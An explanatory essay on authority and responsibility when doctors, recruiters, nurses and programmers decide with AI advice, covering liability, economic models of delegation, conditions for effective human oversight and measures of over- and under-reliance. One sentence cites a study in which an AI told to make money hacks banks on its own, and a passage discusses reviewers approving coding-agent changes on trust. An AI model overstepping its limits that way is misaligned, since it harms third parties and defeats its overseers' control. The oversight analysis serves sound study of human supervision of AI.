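# Authority and responsibility when professionals decide with AI

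## Who decides and who answers when a professional works with AI

Doctors, loan officers and other professionals increasingly make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The system may estimate a risk, recommend an action or flag something that needs attention. Any such arrangement must establish who holds decision authority, which is the power to settle a case by accepting, rejecting or overriding the AI's advice, or by delegating the decision to the AI. It must also establish who answers for the result. Lawyers, economists, psychologists and management scholars have all studied these questions, but they often use the same words for different things, so it helps to define the terms using a single case.

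A patient arrives at a hospital with signs of a stroke. If a clot is the cause, the drug t-PA can dissolve it, but the drug makes a bleed in the brain worse, so a radiologist first checks a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head for bleeding. An AI system that the hospital bought from its developer flags the scan as a possible bleed. The radiologist sees no blood and reports a clear scan, so the patient gets the drug. The bleed was real, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a hypothetical lawsuit with these facts, which researchers presented to mock jurors. A radiologist could also go along with a false flag, and a patient who needed the drug would not get it.

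### Who holds which power

The radiologist has the most visible powers in this case, but other people exercised theirs before she opened the scan.

| Power | What it means in the head-scan case | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Report a bleed, as the flag suggests | Radiologist |
| Reject | Set the flag aside and look for other evidence, such as a colleague's opinion | Radiologist |
| Override | Report "no bleeding" in place of the AI's finding | Radiologist |
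| Delegate | Let the AI's output take effect with no human decision on each scan | Hospital |
| Choose the system | Buy this product, another one or none | Hospital |
| Set the alert threshold | Fix how suspicious a scan must look before the AI flags it | Company, or the hospital if the product allows it |
| Write the workflow | Fix when the radiologist sees the flag and how many times she reads the scan | Hospital |

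Professionals who reject an AI's advice usually override it too, but they can reject it without overriding it. A radiologist who distrusts an AI's flag and asks for a second scan has rejected the advice but not yet replaced it.

By the time the radiologist starts reading, the hospital has already delegated the alerts and the order of the queue to the software, since nobody approves each alert or change, but it has not delegated the diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a product class for software of this kind, and FDA (2020) reviewed a head-bleed detector, CuraRad-ICH, under it. According to the FDA description, a device in this class prioritises urgent scans and notifies clinicians, and passes on nothing else from its analysis of the image. The regulation, in the copy that Innolitics publishes, specifies that the device removes no scans from the queue, that the ordinary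 standard of care remains the default for every case, and that the device does not direct the reader to any particular place in the image. The radiologist therefore learns that the software found something suspicious, but not where.

The alert threshold affects both how many bleeds an AI misses and how many of its alerts are false. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 head scans show a bleed (the figures here are invented). At a low threshold, the AI flags 38 of the 40, along with 96 scans that show no bleed, so about 28% of its alerts are right. At a higher threshold, it flags 32 of the 40 and only 24 of the others. About 57% of its alerts are now right, but it misses eight bleeds instead of two. A radiologist has much better grounds for dismissing an alert at the low threshold than at the higher one, and she may have had no say in which one her hospital uses. False alerts are a grievance among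 users. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists. Only 12 agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 agreed that the time lost to them outweighed the system's benefits. Radiologists with these complaints can dismiss alerts one at a time, but they cannot reduce the number of alerts unless someone gives them access to the threshold.

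Whoever writes the workflow also affects how others will later judge the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports an experiment in which 282 mock jurors each read one of two versions of the head-scan case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. Both versions ended with the same wrong conclusion and the same injury. Nearly 75% of the jurors given the single-reading version found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those given the two-reading version. The jurors were responding to a short written story, and the study did not explore their reasons. They may have given credit for the extra care, which would be sensible, but a radiologist whose hospital schedules time for only one reading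 has little chance to earn that credit.

### Four meanings of responsibility

"Responsibility" can mean a task, accountability, legal liability or moral blame. People switch between these meanings in ordinary talk, and arguments about AI often go wrong when they do.

A task is something a person's role requires them to do. Reading the scan and reporting on it is the radiologist's task, while checking that the software works on the hospital's own scanners is, or should be, someone else's.

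Accountability concerns what happens after a decision. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum", and much of the later literature uses his definition. The actor must explain and justify their actions, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a professional body. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information. By this definition, a company that only publishes its product's accuracy figures is transparent but not yet accountable to anyone.

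Bovens was writing about public bodies in Europe, where outsiders often find it hard to tell who contributed what to a decision. He calls this the problem of many hands and lists several ways a forum can deal with it. It can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Professions typically judge the individual, with a disciplinary tribunal asking whether the physician met professional standards. That seems fair to the physician as long as the physician's own conduct explains most of the outcome. In the head-scan case, a tribunal for doctors would examine the radiologist's reading in detail and might never hear from the person who set the threshold.

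Legal liability is a duty to compensate for harm. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the field, finds that traditional doctrine places this duty on clinicians, but that the use of AI raises the question of how to share it with developers, manufacturers and healthcare organisations. Radiologists disagree about who will bear it. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility when an AI system contributes to harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Evidence about the AI's accuracy can also affect liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier mock-juror experiment in which both the AI and the radiologist missed a bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient,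 but only a third did so when the researchers told them how often the AI's negative results are wrong.

Moral blame is the judgement that someone acted badly and deserves reproach. A person or organisation can be liable without being to blame, as when an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong.

The four meanings of "responsible" can apply to different people in the same case, so asking who is responsible for the injury has no single answer until one says which meaning is intended. Suppose a purchasing manager ignored warnings that the software raised so many false alerts that readers would stop heeding them. The radiologist had the task of reading the scan. The head of radiology has to explain the injury to the hospital's board. The hospital, as employer, may have to pay the damages. Many people who heard the whole story would blame the manager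 most.

### Two ways for responsibility and control to come apart

Control here means being able to understand, predict and influence an outcome. *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, by Grote, Parker and Crowston, argues that control and accountability should be aligned and describes two mismatches. A person can be accountable with little or no control, as when a radiologist answers for a bleed she missed in a hurried reading prompted by a flag she could not interpret. A person can also have control without being accountable, as when a manager cuts the second reading to save time and no tribunal or court ever asks why. The two mismatches can be linked, because someone with control may pass accountability to someone without it. For instance, a company could design a product that drives the decision in practice but state in the manual that the physician always decides.

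Control is a matter of degree. Grote and her co-authors cite the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in which pilots could not override flawed software. The radiologist has more control than those pilots, since nothing stops her from writing "no bleeding". Rules and contracts give her complete formal authority, which is the right to decide. Her real authority, meaning her actual influence on the decision, depends on whether she has the time and information to use that right well, and on what happens to her if she uses it and is wrong.

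The central question is whether mismatches of this kind lead professionals both to reject AI that would help them and to agree with AI too much. A radiologist who will answer for errors but cannot check the software may have reason to do either. If nobody will ever know what the AI flagged, her safest course may be to ignore it and rely on her own eyes. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. In that case, every disagreement leaves evidence that a lawyer could use against her, and agreeing starts to look safer.

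In the survey of 65 radiologists, only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, while about half trusted it when it agreed with them. They may worry about who answers for a mistake, but an equally possible and simpler explanation is that many false alerts have taught them to distrust the AI. In that case, a better product would change a lot more than moving responsibility around, which would have little effect.

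### Whom people hold responsible

Whether a mismatch affects behaviour through fear of blame depends partly on how people actually assign blame. If observers blamed each party in proportion to its control, the mismatch would largely disappear, at least for moral responsibility. A 2022 experiment presented at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, tested part of this.

Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, had 428 members of the public act as drone operators in a simulation. Some had to choose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone over a populated area, others where to deliver gas masks after a chemical accident. For each option, participants saw how many people could be killed or saved and how likely that was, and they had 30 seconds to choose. Every participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert. The expert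 advised one group of participants, who made the choice themselves, and decided for the other group, who could veto the decision.

Afterwards, participants rated how morally responsible each party was for the collateral damage, on a scale from 1 to 7. The human expert averaged 4.39 and the AI 2.64, although their advice was of the same quality. The AI's programmer averaged 3.69 and its seller 3.81. Participants held themselves equally responsible whichever expert they worked with. Whether the expert advised or decided made almost no difference to the ratings, apart from a small effect on the programmer's.

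The experiment suggests, but only weakly, that people attach little importance to who formally decides. Both groups saw a default option they could change, and the instructions told everyone they were ultimately responsible, so the two roles differed more in name than in substance, as Tolmeijer and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison between the AI and the human expert is also flawed, because people who worked with the AI could assign responsibility to a programmer and a seller as well, while those who worked with the human were not asked about the expert's employer or teachers. The firmer result is that the AI's low responsibility score did not come with a higher score for the person using it.

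Later experiments also found that people hold an AI less responsible than a human in the same position, though the difference can be tiny. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants shifted responsibility towards an adviser whose advice someone had followed, and the shift was between two and three points larger when the adviser was human. Blame can also depend more on what a party did than on whether it is human or AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read stories in which one party tells another to make money and the second decides on its own to hack banks. They put more blame on the party that did the hacking, whether it was human or AI.

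The finding about the user's own share of responsibility has held up less well. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which 1,801 participants imagined that a two-member team at a bank had made a harmful mistake over a loan. Participants held the human member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when they had to imagine being that human. Nyilasy and colleagues favour the explanation that people see the AI as having less autonomy, which leaves the human as the one who could have acted differently. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all four used loan scenarios.

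The drone experiment may have found no such increase because its instructions had already told participants that they were responsible for the outcome, whereas the bank stories left unclear which member of the team had caused the harm. Hospitals can resemble either situation. A written policy may name the radiologist as the person who decides, or the question may first come up after a patient has been hurt. In the second case, the bank studies suggest that observers will tend to hold the human who worked with the AI responsible.

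## Authority on paper and authority in practice

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, used the distinction between formal and real authority to explain why the people at the top of an organisation often do not control what it does. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

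### Why an uninformed person approves

Aghion and Tirole model a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects or none. At the start, all the projects look alike to both of them. Each can put effort into investigating, and more effort raises the chance of learning what every project is worth. The subordinate then recommends a project, and the boss, who has kept the right to decide, can overrule him.

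Suppose there are three projects. One would earn the boss 100, another 60, and the third would lose her 1,000. The subordinate prefers the second, perhaps because it is better for his career. If the boss has investigated, she picks the project worth 100. If she has not, picking at random would lose her 280 on average, doing nothing would earn her nothing, and approving the subordinate's recommendation would earn her 60. Even if she suspects that he is steering her towards his own favourite, she does best to approve it, so he has real authority without formal authority.

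It makes sense for a boss to approve a subordinate's projects without investigating them only if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their interests are not too far apart. If the projects he prefers usually lost her money, she would do better to block them all. How much she knows is partly her choice, since investigating takes time she could spend on something else. A boss with too many decisions to make, or too little time for each, ends up approving projects she would have rejected had she looked into them.

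A professional who receives advice from an AI system can be in the boss's position. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers keep the final sign-off. But the subordinate in the model has his own aims, whereas an AI that reads head scans reflects the choices of other people, such as the company that trained it and whoever set its alert threshold. When a radiologist accepts its flags without checking them, much of the real authority passes to those people, who may never see the patient.

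### Why an employer might leave the human in charge

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to an employer who has both a human worker and an AI. The employer first gives the final decision to one of them. The worker then chooses how much effort to put into finding out what the options are worth. The one without the final decision reports its findings, and the other chooses.

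The worker learns what the options are worth with probability *e*, which depends on his effort. The personal burden of that effort, *g*(*e*), rises faster and faster as *e* increases. The AI learns what the options are worth with probability *E*, at no extra cost, and everyone knows *E*. The employer's favourite option is worth *B* to the employer and *βb* to the worker. The worker's favourite is worth *αB* to the employer and *b* to the worker. Both *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1, and the closer they are to 1, the more the two sides agree.

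| | Employer's payoff | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Worker has the final decision | *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* | *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g*(*e*) |
| AI has the final decision | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* | *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*) |

The worker adds effort until the burden of a little more equals its benefit to him. That benefit is (1 − *Eβ*)*b* when he has the final decision and (1 − *E*)*b* when the AI has it. The first is never smaller, so he works at least as hard when he is in charge. If the AI is in charge, his effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, but if he is in charge, it also lets him choose his own favourite where the employer's would otherwise have gone through. Under either arrangement, he works less as the AI gets better.

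For example, suppose the employer's favourite is worth 100 to the employer and the worker's favourite is worth 90. The worker values his own favourite at 0.8 and the employer's at 0.4, and effort *e* reduces his payoff by *e*²/2.

| Chance that the AI finds the answer | Worker's chance, worker in charge | Employer's payoff, worker in charge | Worker's chance, AI in charge | Employer's payoff, AI in charge |
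|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 80% | 72.0 | – | – |
| 30% | 68% | 70.8 | 56% | 65.3 |
| 50% | 60% | 74.0 | 40% | 68.0 |
| 80% | 48% | 84.8 | 16% | 82.9 |
| 95% | 42% | 92.9 | 4% | 95.2 |

With these figures, the employer should give the AI the final decision only if it finds the answer more than 87.5% of the time. At 80%, the AI is far more likely than the worker to know what is best, but the employer still does better with the worker in charge, because the worker then makes three times the effort. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Athey as saying that an employer may want to leave people in charge because it motivates them to pay attention.

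The 30% row shows why an employer may prefer a less reliable AI. The system sometimes finds the answer, but the worker slackens by more than it contributes, and the employer would be better off with no AI at all. In this example, the AI has to succeed more than 40% of the time to be worth having, even when it costs nothing. (The working paper also offers a shortcut for comparing the two arrangements, but the shortcut turns the ratio of effort levels upside down and would favour the AI in every case like this one. The figures in the table come directly from the payoffs.)

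Athey and colleagues also show that an employer may gain from what they call antagonistic AI, whose recommendations the worker dislikes. Miller gives the example of hiring managers who prefer applicants like themselves. An AI without that bias would recommend other people, so the managers would read every application carefully to argue for their own candidates. The employer gets more effort, but also the biased hiring it wanted to stop. It could let the AI overrule the managers instead, but then they would have little reason to read the applications.

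Two features of the model limit how well it applies to a radiologist. First, the AI in the basic version either finds the right answer or gives no answer, so the worker never has to catch its mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main reason for having a radiologist check a flag. Second, authority makes the worker try harder only because it lets him get his own way. If he wants exactly what his employer wants (*β* = 1), the two effort conditions become identical and being in charge adds no motivation. A radiologist and her hospital both want the bleed found, so for professionals like her, the argument for human authority has to rest on something else, such as what she can see that the AI cannot.

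### What happened when recruiters worked with better and worse AI

In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a person can either rely on an AI that may be wrong or spend effort to be certain of the right answer. Suppose the effort of checking is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a right answer. If the AI is wrong in 15% of cases, checking is worthwhile, and the person is always right. If the AI is wrong in only 5% of cases, checking isn't worth the effort, so the person accepts the advice and is right 95% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, but the person is still better off because the saved effort is worth more than the lost accuracy. An employer or a patient who gets nothing from the saved effort would be worse off.

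To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform and gave each of them 44 job applications for a software engineering post. They had to decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so he knew which decisions were right. He paid the recruiters their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

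He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. Everyone judged four applications alone and eight more with their assigned system, if they had one, and got feedback after each. Only the last 32 applications counted. The main analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below combine the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each system.

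| AI's own accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The effect on time is large. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, although they did not open significantly more of the information in it. The effect on accuracy is much weaker than the summary of Dell'Acqua's paper suggests. The gap of one percentage point between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that took account of recruiters' confidence, those with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

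Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the recruiters relied on their AI systems too little. Those with the 85% system were right far less often than the system was, and would have gained about ten points by accepting everything it recommended. Those with the almost perfect system knew how good it was, but departed from its advice often enough to lose about 15 points. In the model, a person who makes an effort will be right, but these recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so staying alert could not help them much.

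Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the better system as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the worse one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, so the recruiters may have reacted to the wording instead of the numbers. Such a reaction would still fit the broader version of the theory in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), in which workers' effort depends on how capable they think the AI is, and they can misjudge it.

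*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) is the nearest later test, though it uses a different task, online fact-checking. People made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, which supports what was already the strongest part of the recruiter study. But people also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own judgement. The best policy that Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest, which looks more attractive than making the AI worse to keep people attentive.

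None of this tests the claim that authority itself motivates people. The recruiters had the final decision in every group, and only the quality of the AI varied. To test it, an experiment would have to keep the AI the same and vary who has the final decision.

### What a usable override requires

If formal authority is not enough, it should be possible to say what else a person needs before a right to override the AI becomes a real power. Five conditions follow from the argument so far:

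- Her decision must change what happens (causal power).
- She must have access to the facts about the case and about the AI.
- She must have time to use them.
- She must be competent to judge them.
- Nobody should punish her simply for using the power.

Researchers who study human oversight, the supervision of an AI system by people who can intervene, have published similar lists. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into monitoring and intervening, and lists what each requires.

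| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Causal power | Authority to act, and an action that is available |
| Access to the facts | Epistemic access | Information that people can obtain, notice and interpret |
| Time | A factor that can weaken epistemic access and causal power | Part of whether intervening is feasible |
| Competence | Included in the other conditions | Skills and expertise |
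| No punishment | A possible influence on intentions | Willingness to act, and the economic and reputational cost of acting |

A person does not gain causal power from what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a process that ignores the person's input by default. Causal power does not require control over the software itself. Someone who reviews university applications with an AI may have enough of it if they can disregard the AI's ranking and report problems to the provider.

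Access to the facts depends on the product and on when the person sees its output. The head-bleed detector, for example, does not show the radiologist the suspicious region, so she has less to go on. Seeing the AI's output first can also make a person notice mainly the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues therefore suggest that people could form their own view before they see the output, as the two-reading workflow in the head-scan case allows.

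Professionals may accept an AI's advice to save time and effort, even when nobody is timing them. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept the AI's advice or work out the case alone. If she is right in 90% of cases and the AI in 85%, working it out improves her chances by five percentage points. If that improvement is worth less to her than the effort, she will accept the advice, even though she knows she is the better judge. An employer that schedules too few minutes per case makes it harder to override the AI, whatever its policy on who decides.

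Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list because a competent person is someone who knows what to do and can do it, which their other conditions already cover. That avoids redundancy, but in practice it helps to consider competence separately because it has a different remedy. A novice needs training even with a better screen, but training does little for an expert whose screen leaves out the relevant facts.

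Sterz and colleagues also list self-control, which the five conditions leave out. A person can have the power, the facts and the time and still be unable to concentrate, perhaps because she is exhausted or because almost nothing ever goes wrong. The researchers treat this as a lack of self-control, although the cause may be a badly designed job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, therefore recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy for people who oversee AI.

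The lists differ most over punishment. Suppose a doctor knows that the AI is wrong and is able to overrule it, but expects trouble from her employer if she does. Sterz and colleagues define an unattractive option as still a real one, so she has causal power, knowledge and self-control, which together make her morally responsible for the outcome. If she gives in, she lacks a fitting intention, and the fault appears to be hers. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding, but their definition treats this as a defect in the person. Gaube and colleagues treat the burden of intervening as a feature of the situation, which makes it easier to see that the employer created it and could remove it.

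### Care managers, nurses and programmers

NaviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the news site STAT reported that supervisors had told the company's care managers to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left the care managers almost no discretion. If it applied to the average across a caseload, they could extend one patient's stay, but only by shortening another's.

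Care managers in this position could have the facts, the training and the time to see that a patient needs another week. They would still risk punishment for allowing it, because a justified extension counts against them just as an unjustified one does. The target would give the algorithm's prediction real authority, even though on paper the prediction was only a guide.

That analysis depends on the reports being true. Also in November 2023, families of patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether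 they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling is not a finding that UnitedHealth did what the families allege.

In 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported on a nurse at a California hospital where an alert indicated that a cancer patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse had worked with cancer patients for 15 years and was confident that the alert was wrong. Hospital rules let her override it only with a doctor's approval; otherwise, she had to follow the sepsis protocol. She said she would face discipline if she overrode the alert and turned out to be mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, as the protocol required.

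There is a case for requiring a doctor's approval before a nurse overrides a sepsis alert. Sepsis can kill quickly, a blood test does little harm by comparison, and a second opinion protects patients from a nurse's overconfidence. But the rule gives formal authority to a doctor who may not have seen the patient and must choose between conflicting recommendations from the nurse and the alert. A doctor too busy to come to the bedside can approve either without knowing which is right, and will share the blame if they approve the override and the nurse is wrong. The hospital would make better use of the nurse's knowledge if the doctor had to examine the patient or speak to the nurse before deciding, and if the nurse were not disciplined for a reasonable judgement that proved mistaken.

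Programmers who supervise AI coding agents, which write code and run commands by themselves, usually have more causal power than the nurse. They can reject a change outright, and many agents ask for permission before running a command. Time is the condition they are most likely to lack. Suppose an agent writes 3,000 lines of code in a day and a programmer can carefully read 300 lines an hour (both figures are invented). Reading it all would take her ten hours, on top of her other work. Like the overloaded boss, she will approve some changes on trust.

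A high approval rate does not show that this has happened. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are harmful, a reviewer who catches every harmful action approves 98%, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%, so their approval rates are almost the same. An employer that wants to know whether its programmers have real authority would learn more from the share of known errors they catch, including errors it has planted as a test.

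As an AI improves, it becomes harder to pay people to check its work carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes earlier work by Bastani and Cachon, who found that under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping people attentive rises rapidly with the AI's accuracy. Suppose a careful check takes a code reviewer a dollar's worth of effort and always catches an error, and she earns a bonus for each correct result. The check affects her bonus only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong once in ten cases, a $10 bonus makes checking worthwhile. If it is wrong once in 100 cases, the bonus has to be $100, and the employer must also pay it for all the results that would have been correct anyway. Planting errors would avoid the problem in this simple example. If the employer plants an error in one of every ten cases and pays $10 for each one caught, the reviewer earns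 back the value of her effort however accurate the AI becomes, and the employer pays about a dollar per case. The employer would also have to make sure every planted error was removed before the code went into use.

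## Over-reliance, under-reliance and whether overrides help

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. A code reviewer who catches every planted error may therefore still use an AI badly if she also rejects a lot of correct code. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers and found several ways of measuring these kinds of reliance, which can classify the same decision differently.

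### How researchers measure reliance

The easiest way to measure reliance is to count how often people agree with the AI, or how often they change their answer after seeing its advice. Neither count depends on whether the AI was right, which is also the weakness of a code reviewer's approval rate. Asking people how much they trust the AI does not solve the problem. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and that a person who is short of time may follow a system she does not trust.

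A better approach is to compare each decision with the correct answer. The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right recommendations that the person rejects. But this measure counts a radiologist as over-relying on the AI whenever both miss a bleed, even if she would have missed it without the AI.

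Ten of the 22 papers avoid this problem. In these studies, people answer before they see the AI's answer, and the analysis covers only the cases where just one of the two answers is right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and theirs is wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong.

Suppose a radiologist's first reading differs from the AI's on 40 scans. The AI is right about 30 of them and she switches to its answer on 18 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. She is right about the other ten and keeps her answer on eight of those, so her relative self-reliance is 80%. She ends up right on 26 of the 40 scans, compared with ten if she had never switched and 30 if she had always switched.

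This method has drawbacks too. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions, people do not make an independent judgement before the AI gives its advice, and that people who have already committed to an answer may stick to it. It is also unclear how far the results apply to professionals, since 20 of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. About a third of the papers used a simulated AI.

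### When reasonable advice turns out to be wrong

All of these measures score a decision by its outcome, which can be unfair to the person who made it. Suppose an AI reports no bleeding on 100 scans that look the same to a radiologist. She knows the AI is correct on about 95% of such scans, and she has no other information about the patients. If she accepts its advice every time, she will be wrong on about five scans. She cannot do better, because she has no way to tell those five from the rest. Yet her over-reliance rate is 100%, because she accepted every wrong recommendation.

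Whether she over-relied is therefore a separate question from whether she did anything wrong. Automation bias, giving a machine's output more weight as evidence than it deserves, would be a fault, but she gave the output the weight it deserved. A colleague who accepts the same advice without opening the scans has been careless in all 100 cases, even though the usual measure would count the 95 that turn out well as appropriate reliance.

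A fairer test compares the person's performance with how well a perfectly rational person could have done with the same information. If a careful reader could have seen faint signs of blood on three of the five scans, only those three errors should count against the radiologist. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, cite an argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that some experiments give participants too little information for even an ideal decision-maker to find the right answer. Some of the over-reliance that researchers record in those experiments is therefore unavoidable. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* similarly argues that a person would need something like a "God's eye view" of an AI's advice to follow it whenever it is right and overrule it whenever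 it is wrong.

### One expert, 1,000 cases

Looking at many cases reduces the effect of luck and shows that one person can both over-rely and under-rely on an AI. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows bleeding, and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. An expert accepts or overrides each answer. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding one means giving the other.

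| | Expert accepts | Expert overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 810 (final decision right) | 90 (final decision wrong) | 900 |
| AI is wrong | 70 (final decision wrong) | 30 (final decision right) | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The expert and the AI together are right 840 times, which is worse than the AI alone. Under-reliance causes more of her mistakes than over-reliance does (90, compared with 70), even though her under-reliance rate is only 10% and her over-reliance rate is 70%. This is because the AI gives right advice much more often than wrong advice.

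Schoeffer and colleagues set out the general arithmetic. The final decision is right when the person accepts right advice or overrides wrong advice. The AI alone would have been right in every case where its advice was right, whether she accepted it or not. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves a simple result:

*Gain from having the expert = helpful overrides − harmful overrides*

Here, the gain is 30 − 90 = −60, the difference between 840 and 900. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right, and only a quarter of this expert's are.

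She is still doing better than chance, because she overrides 30% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice. If she had chosen 120 cases to override at random, about 12 overrides would have helped and 108 would have done harm, and she would have been right 804 times. Her skill adds 36 correct decisions, but the AI is wrong so rarely that most of her overrides replace a right answer.

If she were told to trust the AI more and dropped half of her overrides at random, her results would improve to 870 right decisions, but she would accept 85 of the AI's 100 wrong answers instead of 70. If she were told to trust it less and doubled her overrides of both right and wrong answers, she would catch 60 of the wrong answers but reject 180 of the right ones, and would be right only 780 times. To reduce both kinds of error, she has to choose better which cases to override. If 80 of her 120 overrides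 fell on wrong answers, she would be right 940 times.

This also makes it easy to misread experiments on ways to help people use AI, such as showing them the AI's reasons. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that accuracy can rise just because people accept more of the AI's recommendations. If an explanation persuaded the expert to accept every recommendation, her score would rise from 840 to 900, even though she would no longer catch any errors.

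The conclusion changes if some errors are much worse than others. The expert makes three harmful overrides for every helpful one, so she is worth having if each helpful override prevents more than three times the harm that each harmful one causes. In the head-scan case, it is a medical question whether a missed bleed is worse than an untreated clot, and by how much, and an accuracy figure doesn't account for that difference.

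### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To compare different tasks, the paper expresses differences in performance in standard deviations, which reflect how much individual results vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

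People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 for tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which most resemble accepting or overriding advice. For tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

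The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study that used the same type of participants, the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Change from AI alone |
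|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |

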